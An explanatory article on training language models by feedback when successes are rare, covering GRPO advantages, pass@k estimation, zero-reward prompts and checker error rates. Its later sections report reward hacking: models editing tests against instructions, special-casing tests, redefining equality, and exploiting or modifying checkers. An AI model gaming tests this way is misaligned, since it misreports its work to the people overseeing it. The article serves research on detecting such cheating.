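# Training AI models by feedback when they rarely produce acceptable outputs

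## How feedback training works and why it depends on the model's own samples

Feedback training changes an AI model's behaviour by scoring its outputs. The trainer draws several outputs from the model, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, which write text one token, or word fragment, at a time. In pretraining, these models first learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Feedback training comes later and accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant.

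Feedback training can act only on outputs that the model already produces. If a model solves a problem once in five attempts, training has successes to build on. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, a trainer who draws sixteen outputs will almost certainly see sixteen failures, and the algorithm has no better outputs to reinforce. Rare or absent successes are therefore a problem for anyone who wants a model to do something it cannot yet do, and the problem is harder where nobody can reliably tell a success from a failure.

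### Sampling, judging, updating

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and it changes during training. The *base model* is the model before the feedback training in question begins. Many papers reserve that term for a model fresh from pretraining, but here it may already have had other training. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy, and the *reward* is the number that a judge of some kind gives it.

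OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a fine-tuning service that the company is winding down, describes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. It then samples again from the updated model. Algorithms differ in detail, but almost the only difference that matters to a newcomer is where the grade comes from.

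Feedback can come from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and asked which was better. Having people score everything would have been impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for everything that no person watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

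Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this design to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

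Where a program can test correctness, an automatic checker can replace both the people and the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a school mathematics problem, its checker extracts the final number from the rollout, compares it with the known answer, and gives 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the checker compared final answers in mathematics and ran test cases on programs. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit the reward models' errors in long training runs. It used reward models for general requests, where no program can test the answer.

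A checker of this kind gives an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the finished output. A *process reward* grades intermediate steps as well.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer has a good output and trains the model to reproduce it token by token. A pretrained model usually needs some of this before its samples are worth judging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to unrelated facts and fragments of web pages. A model that has also gone through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops.

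*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same terms. Both methods calculate a change to the model that would make some text more likely, then multiply that change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a human-selected dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the text comes from the policy and the coefficient depends on the reward.

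Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of an answer that the model would practically never sample, because someone else supplies it. This requires someone who has the answer. Feedback needs only a judge, and a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues listed this first among the things they wanted from the method. But without demonstrations, the policy has to find the behaviour through its own sampling. Lambert observes that RLHF "requires a strong starting point" and cannot solve every problem alone, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want and training can over-optimise it. A strong starting point also matters because feedback has little to reinforce when the model rarely succeeds.

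### The policy gradient

Most of the algorithms in use belong to one family, the policy gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, reduces them to one line, which for whole outputs reads:

Δθ ∝ A × ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a rollout, θ is the weights, and πθ(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y. The gradient term on the right is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the log probability of producing y. The number A measures how good y was. If A is positive, the weights move in that direction and y becomes more likely. If A is negative, they move the opposite way, and if A is zero, they do not move.

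The raw reward could serve as A, but it makes a noisy guide. On an easy prompt, where nearly every rollout succeeds, one more success carries little news. Algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout did than some baseline. PPO, the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains an extra network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, at a considerable cost in memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

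advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

DeepSeek used groups of 64 in that work and groups of 16 for *DeepSeek-R1*. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so in a correct solution of several thousand tokens, the false starts get the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Training can distinguish between them only over many rollouts.

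### Eight rollouts, with and without a success

If one rollout in a group of 8 is correct and gets reward 1, and the other seven are wrong and get reward 0, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 ÷ 0.33, or about −0.38. The update therefore pushes the model towards the correct rollout seven times as strongly as it pushes it away from each wrong one. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every GRPO group.

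| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If none of the eight rollouts is correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the prompt, and the compute used for the eight rollouts is wasted. The same happens when all eight rollouts are correct, though this does less harm.

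Changing the scale of the rewards does not help when every sample in a group fails. Some systems give −1 for a wrong answer, but subtracting the mean removes the penalty, so eight rewards of −1 produce eight advantages of zero, just as eight rewards of 0 do. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not help either. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits it, so a single success in eight would have an advantage of 0.875, but a group with no successes still yields zero. A PPO-style baseline can give failures a negative advantage while its predictions are too optimistic. That makes the sampled failures less likely but does not identify which of the many other outputs would have been right.

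When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the policy can still learn from the rollouts if they differ in some other way that is rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* added a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. If all sixteen answers to a prompt are wrong but only some are properly tagged, the advantages are no longer zero, but the policy learns only to use the tags. A good deal of later research concerns whether a trainer can find differences among wrong answers that help the policy learn to produce correct ones.

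*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts in its group, so rarer successes get more weight. This is useful if the success is real, but a lucky guess gets the same advantage, which is 2.65 in the first row of the table with a success. OpenAI advises customers to make their tasks "guess-proof" because a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning.

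### How often a group comes up empty

Let p be the success rate, the probability that one rollout on a given prompt is acceptable. The usual measure for repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is acceptable. For one prompt and independent rollouts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its prompts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, and checked its code with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one rollout per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

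Averages like these hide large differences between prompts. Three of the problems that Chen and colleagues print had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest for one that undoes a simple scrambling of a text. GRPO needs a group with at least one success and at least one failure. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) gives the probability of that as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the success rate and N is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts, the probability is 57% for the easiest problem, 77% for the middle one and 4% for the hardest. A trainer would need about 25 groups, or 200 rollouts, to expect one success on the unscrambling problem, and a million rollouts if the success rate were one in a million. How large p must be for training to start is a question of *coverage*, the probability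 that the base model gives to good outputs.

Researchers call such a reward *sparse*, a word they use for two different conditions. A reward can be sparse within a rollout because it arrives only at the end. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes this problem in models that call software tools over many steps and receive a grade only for the final answer. A reward can also be sparse across rollouts because almost all of them earn nothing. A model that solves half its problems under an outcome reward has only the first condition and learns quite well. The second condition produces groups in which no rollout earns a reward. Human comparisons can have this problem too. When Christiano and colleagues replaced their human judges with a program that used the true Atari score, pairs of clips in which neither scored anything were fairly common, and the program could only mark them as ties.

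Wasted groups are common in practice. In one agent-training setup, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of the rollouts in each training batch had zero advantage, counting both groups that all succeeded and groups that all failed. These rollouts also shrink the update, because the algorithm averages over the whole batch. If half the rollouts contribute nothing, the update is half as large. *Max Out GRPO Signal* reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard mathematics problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two training runs and found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. The correlation doesn't establish that these problems caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems completely whatever the cause of its weakness.

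One common response is to discard groups whose samples all receive the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. Adding this step to several other changes raised its AIME score from 42 to 50. The filter makes each update more informative, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it does so by discarding the hard prompts, which remain unsolved.

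The model may still learn to solve these prompts, because training on other prompts updates the same weights. *DAPO* began with a model that scored near 0% on AIME and reached 50% by training on 17,000 other competition problems. The model must have solved enough of those problems at least occasionally, or the filter would have had nothing to let through, and what it learned from them carried over to AIME. According to OpenAI's guide, a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. That holds if the model fails every training prompt, but a model that scores zero on the target task has much better prospects if it can sometimes solve related problems.

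## Measuring how often the model really succeeds

If every attempt at a task is marked wrong, the model may be unable to do the task. It may also succeed too rarely for the sample to show it, such as once in fifty attempts when the trainer drew only sixteen, or it may have given right answers that the checker failed to recognise. A checker can also accept wrong outputs. Before choosing a remedy, a trainer needs an estimate of the success rate p for each prompt and some evidence that the outputs counted as successes are correct.

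The success rate depends on the sampling conditions as well as the model, so the trainer first fixes the prompt format, temperature and token limit, preferably at the values that training will use. Temperature controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely ones, and the token limit cuts off rollouts that run too long. Chen and colleagues found that one of their Codex models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. More varied samples are each less likely to work, but a large set of them is more likely to include at least one that does.

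The trainer then draws n rollouts for each prompt, runs the checker on all of them and estimates p as c/n, where c is the number accepted. Each prompt needs its own estimate, because the average across prompts does not show whether GRPO will have any training signal. If every prompt has a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will contain a success. If the model always solves one prompt in a hundred and never solves the others, the average is also 1%, but no group has mixed results.

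### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased. On average it comes out too low, because sampling error in c/n does not cancel when the formula raises it to a power. They used this estimator instead, and averaged it over all prompts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 rollouts and 1 success, there are 252 ways to choose 5 rollouts, and 126 of them leave out the success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252, or 50%, while the naive formula gives 41%.

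The estimator needs at least k rollouts, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem to estimate pass@100. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it also assumes that the rollouts are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and that the number of rollouts is reasonably large relative to k. Counting the test cases passed by a single program as separate attempts breaks the first assumption, so the result is not a pass@k.

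### What zero successes prove

When the checker accepts none of the n rollouts, the estimate of p is zero, and so is the estimate of pass@k for every k up to n. Such a prompt is a *zero-reward prompt*, but its true success rate may still be above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

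| Rollouts, all failures | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A run of 128 failures is compatible with a success rate of 2.3%. A prompt with that success rate would produce at least one success in about 17% of groups of eight, so GRPO would occasionally get an update from it. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million would take about three million failures.

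A trainer who cares more about a type of task than about any single prompt can pool rollouts across prompts. If the model fails all 128 rollouts on each of 100 prompts, its average success rate is below about 0.023% at the same confidence, although its rate on one of those prompts could still be 2%. Judging prompts individually is riskier. If the model's true success rate is 2.3% on each of 1,000 prompts, about 50 of them would show no success in 128 rollouts, and a trainer who discarded every zero-reward prompt as impossible would wrongly discard those 50.

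### "Unlearnable" prompts

Sampling error of this kind mattered in a dispute over whether some prompts resist training altogether. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained small models with GRPO on mathematics problems. They classed a prompt as hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard prompt "unlearnable" if it produced correct rollouts during training but still had a success rate below 10% at the end, as estimated from 32 rollouts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard prompts were unlearnable. Supplying more correct rollouts did not help, and the researchers concluded that the model represents these problems badly.

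Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with the same model, using five training runs on 1,023 prompts from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" prompts, at roughly a third of its rate on the learnable ones. This confirmed that it learned some prompts more slowly, but the list of those prompts was unstable.

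The team began with 292 prompts that a reference checkpoint solved in at most 10% of 128 rollouts. The published rule excludes a prompt if even one training run gave it no reward. With five runs, this left 74 prompts. When the team excluded only prompts that earned no reward in any of the five runs, 228 remained. The 154 additional prompts earned reward in some runs but not in others. Single runs left 145 to 150 prompts, so the rule for combining runs affected the count far more than the choice of run did. A lack of reward also did not mean that the model could not solve a prompt. The published rule removed 218 prompts for lack of reward, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later evaluation with 128 rollouts per prompt.

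Chakma and colleagues evaluated one fixed model twice and compared the two lists of hard prompts to find out how much of the instability came from sampling alone. They measured agreement as the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With 32 rollouts per prompt, agreement was 0.80. Agreement between separately trained models was 0.75, so most of the disagreement between training runs would have appeared even if the models had been identical.

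The team then calculated how agreement depends on the number of rollouts. The number of successes for a prompt with success rate p follows a binomial distribution, so the team could calculate how likely the prompt is to land on the hard list each time, then average over the estimated spread of success rates in the dataset. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 rollouts per prompt, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. Reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 rollouts, and 0.95 would take 2,111. Before drawing the samples for 40 and 64 rollouts, the team recorded predictions of 0.81 and 0.84. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87.

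These budgets apply to one small model, one dataset and a cut-off of 10%. A dataset with few prompts near the cut-off would need fewer rollouts. With only eight rollouts, a single success is a rate of 12.5%, so a 10% cut-off classifies a prompt as "hard" only if it has no successes. Splitting the budget also wastes information. Treating 128 rollouts as one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while requiring four blocks of 32 to all classify the prompt as hard gave 0.79.

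Unequal sample sizes also distorted some of the evidence for Chen, He and Zhao's explanation. They had found that correct rollouts on "unlearnable" prompts push the model's weights in less consistent directions than correct rollouts on easy prompts do. But the directions are averages over correct rollouts, and hard prompts have fewer of these (a median of 8, against 65 for easy prompts), so their averages are noisier. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of correct rollouts, the ratio between the two groups' similarity scores fell from 2.3 to 1.5. Only 28 of 71 "unlearnable" prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and they were the easier ones, so the gap for the whole group remains unknown.

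An unreliable list may do little harm if a trainer uses it only to choose data. The team compared two definitions of difficulty. One removed over five times as much usable training signal as the other, but the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. The list does much more harm when someone uses it to decide that a particular prompt is beyond the model.

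### Failures that do not show inability

A rollout that hits the token limit before giving an answer normally scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Chakma and colleagues used a limit of 1,024 tokens for most of their work and repeated one evaluation with 5,120. The share of truncated rollouts fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, and the share from which the checker could not extract an answer fell from 9.8% to 3.3%, so nearly all the extraction failures at the lower limit had been truncations. Raising the limit changed the list of hard prompts no more than repeating the evaluation at the same limit did. With another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the checker could not find an answer in 79% of rollouts, and two-thirds of the prompts counted as hard. The team did not count this result as evidence because it mostly reflected the token limit.

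The wording around a problem can matter just as much. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models score far worse on mathematics when the evaluator wraps the problem in the official chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Reinforcement learning experiments that start with this template therefore probably underestimate what the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers and official or standardised evaluations of the same models.

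Both problems are easy to guard against. The trainer can count truncated rollouts, unreadable answers and readable wrong answers separately, then repeat the measurement with a higher length limit and with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the success rate jumps, the model already had the ability and was failing at something else.

### Why rare successes are often false

*False acceptance* is a positive judgement of an output that is in fact unacceptable. When real successes are rare, even a small rate of false acceptance can swamp them. If f is the probability that the checker accepts a wrong output, and the checker accepts every right one, then:

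share of accepted outputs that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the model's success rate p is 0.1% and the checker accepts a fraction f = 1% of incorrect rollouts. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts them all. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 incorrect ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted rollouts are correct, or about 9%. With the same checker and a success rate of 20%, about 96% of accepted rollouts are correct.

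| True success rate p | Correct share of acceptances, f = 1% | Correct share of acceptances, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

A checker that is adequate for ordinary training can therefore be useless on the hardest prompts. Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. If a model cannot solve a task and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of outputs at random, there is a 72% chance that the model will appear to solve the task at least once in 128 attempts.

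In principle, one can subtract the false acceptances. If the checker accepts 1.1% of rollouts and f is known to be 1%, p must be about 0.1%. But if f is really 1.1%, p is zero, and few people know their checker's error rate that precisely. Reading the accepted rollouts is more reliable, and there are few to read when successes are rare. A thousand rollouts in this example would give about eleven. Whoever reads them should check the reasoning as well as the answer, because Chen, He and Zhao found that correct final answers on their "unlearnable" prompts often followed incoherent or mistaken steps. A trainer who wants sound reasoning would have to count such answers as false acceptances.

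### How often automatic checkers are wrong

The direction of a checker's errors depends largely on what it checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the question. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. Such errors make p look lower than it is.

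Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. HumanEval, the problem set from the Codex work, averages fewer than eight tests per problem. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold, models' pass@k scores fell by up to 19% to 29%. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix faults in real software projects. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker that revised its attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

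Language models that judge answers also tend to accept too much, though some reject too much. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, while a model judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. With the model judge's error rates, only 38% of the answers it accepted would be correct if the true success rate were 20%, and about one in 400 if it were 0.1%. Some model judges accept a response that consists only of a colon. Human judges also make errors, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

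Almost all of these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, and they can change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no answer key that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A trainer therefore has to measure a checker on outputs from the model being trained, and do so again as training proceeds.

A checker's errors do more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, the trainers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the trainers reversed only 30%. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, the errors had a trigger: the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python". The policy's real accuracy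 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. A policy that rarely earns legitimate reward is especially vulnerable to this. Gupta and Joshi report that if the model could modify its own checker, cheating took hold most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

Giving a model tasks whose tests it cannot pass honestly can show whether it exploits tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model alter the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. The models being tested were told to follow the instructions, so every pass violates them. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers removed altered tests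 that the original correct patch or an empty patch could pass.

When one expected value in the tests had been changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of those drawn from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems. Some models cheated by editing the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, counted calls to a function so that it could give a different answer the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

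The rate of cheating also depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped the model from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. When Zhong and colleagues let the models flag a task for human attention and quit, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

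These percentages are most relevant to tasks that a model almost never solves, because cheating may be its most likely way to pass them. They are not false acceptance rates for ordinary tasks, where a model can often pass honestly and has less reason to cheat. A trainer who suspects cheating can make impossible copies of the training tasks and compare the pass rates. If the model passes the copies as often as the originals, its passes on the originals are poor evidence of ability.

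Feedback training itself can teach a model to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments where it could cheat. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, which it had not seen in training, rose from 3% to 38%. Newer models still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special prompt and on 20% with a prompt against cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

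A measurement of a model's ability can depend mostly on how cheating is counted. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, and roughly ten times that when it counted them as successes.

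### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Even with an accurate checker, a rising success rate does not show that the model learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

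Researchers disagree about what caused the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training shifts the model towards retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) offers an explanation that does not require the model to have memorised the test. It argues that random rewards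 do less damage to a model that is already fairly accurate, because fewer of its wrong answers get rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked test questions cannot fully explain such gains. They also trained two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its original training, on exactly the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average (4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of rollouts), which suggests that the gains depend on something about the model besides the quality of its samples. Results varied enormously between runs. The later version started at 13.5% and its best run reached 80%, so a single impressive run with random rewards is weak evidence of what usually happens.

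A training run with random rewards is a useful control when measuring p. If the model improves nearly as much in that run as it does with correct rewards, the original measurement probably missed ability that the model already had, or the test questions had leaked into its training data. Even a careful measurement of p doesn't fully predict how a model will respond to training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

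## Working out whether rare successes are enough

A trainer who has estimated the success rate p can work out how often a GRPO group will contain both successes and failures, which it needs to provide a training signal. With 16 rollouts per group, the probability is 81% at p = 0.1, 1.6% at p = 0.001 and 0.016% at p = 0.00001. When p is small, the probability is close to 16p, so it takes about 1/p rollouts to get one useful group. Larger groups do not reduce this number, because a group of 32 is about twice as likely to contain a success but uses twice as many rollouts.

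Suppose each training step draws 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in all. At a success rate of one in 1,000, a step would contain about eight successes, and training could start. At one in 100,000, a success would occur about every 12 steps, and at one in a million, about every 122. If success rates differ widely between prompts, nearly all of these successes will come from the easier prompts.

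### Why progress starts slowly

Counting successes shows how often a useful update occurs, but not how far it moves the policy. The simplest case is a policy with two possible outputs, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Language models use a function called the softmax to turn scores into probabilities. With two outputs, only the difference θ between their scores matters, and the probability of the good output is

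p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A small increase in θ raises p at the rate p(1 − p). Reward training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward is p itself, so this slope is also p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the speed at which the success rate improves:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Supervised fine-tuning on the good output increases log p instead, and the slope of log p is 1 − p. The speed is then

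dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

Both formulas contain one factor of p because a given change in score adds little probability to an unlikely output. The formula for reward training has a second factor of p because the policy rarely samples the good output. Starting from p = 0.0001, reward training takes about 10,000 units of time to reach a success rate of one half, while supervised fine-tuning takes about 10. The time grows roughly as 1/p for reward training and as the logarithm of 1/p for supervised fine-tuning, where p is the starting success rate.

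| Starting success rate | Groups of 16 with mixed results | Time to reach 50% with rewards | Time to reach 50% with demonstrations | Bits per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 13 | 3.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 | 5.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,013 | 7.9 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 10,017 | 10.2 | 0.0015 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 100,022 | 12.5 | 0.00018 |

A policy that starts with a success rate of 0.01% spends about 99% of this time below 1% and then improves quickly. The reward curve can therefore stay flat for a long time while the policy learns steadily, provided that some successes occur. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the rare updates, but in groups of 16 this shortens the early plateau only by a factor of about √15, or 3.9, and the time still grows as 1/p, where p is the starting success rate.

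The last column of the table gives the average information in a pass/fail judgement, which is the entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When half of a model's outputs are acceptable, each judgement of whether an output is acceptable provides one bit of information. When only one output in 10,000 is acceptable, a judgement provides 0.0015 bits on average, so a trainer needs about 680 judgements to gain one bit. At that rate, a success provides 13.3 bits and a failure provides almost none, whereas every demonstration of an acceptable output provides 13.3 bits.

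### A run that never started

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes a first attempt in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model, so every rollout failed and no group produced an update. Verma blames the choice of task, the lack of easier versions to start from, and not checking beforehand that groups would have mixed results. The reward began to rise when Verma switched to an easier starting task and increased the difficulty from there.

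Verma now decides before each launch when to stop a run that has produced no reward. But steps with no reward are, on their own, a poor reason to stop. In a later run with a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, 70% of steps had zero reward, and Verma had written the order to stop the run before finding that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. At that rate, the chance that a run begins with nine zero-reward steps in a row is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, and the chance that it begins with 156 is practically zero.

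After n failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so a trainer who is willing to work with a success rate as low as p can stop after about 3/p consecutive failures. For p = 0.001, that means about 3,000 rollouts, which is less than one step in the example with 512 prompts. The trainer should also check why the rollouts failed. In another of Verma's runs, on a small arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens had cut off every rollout before it was finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model went on to earn nearly the maximum reward.

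### The least sampling that any algorithm needs

So far, the trainer has only sampled from the policy and waited for good outputs. A cleverer algorithm might search for them more efficiently, but Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved limits on how much this can help. They counted the outputs that the algorithm samples separately from those it submits for judgment.

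In their setting, the trainer wants the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The *coverage coefficient* C compares this best policy, π*, with the base model. It is the largest value, over all prompts x and outputs y, of the ratio

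π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

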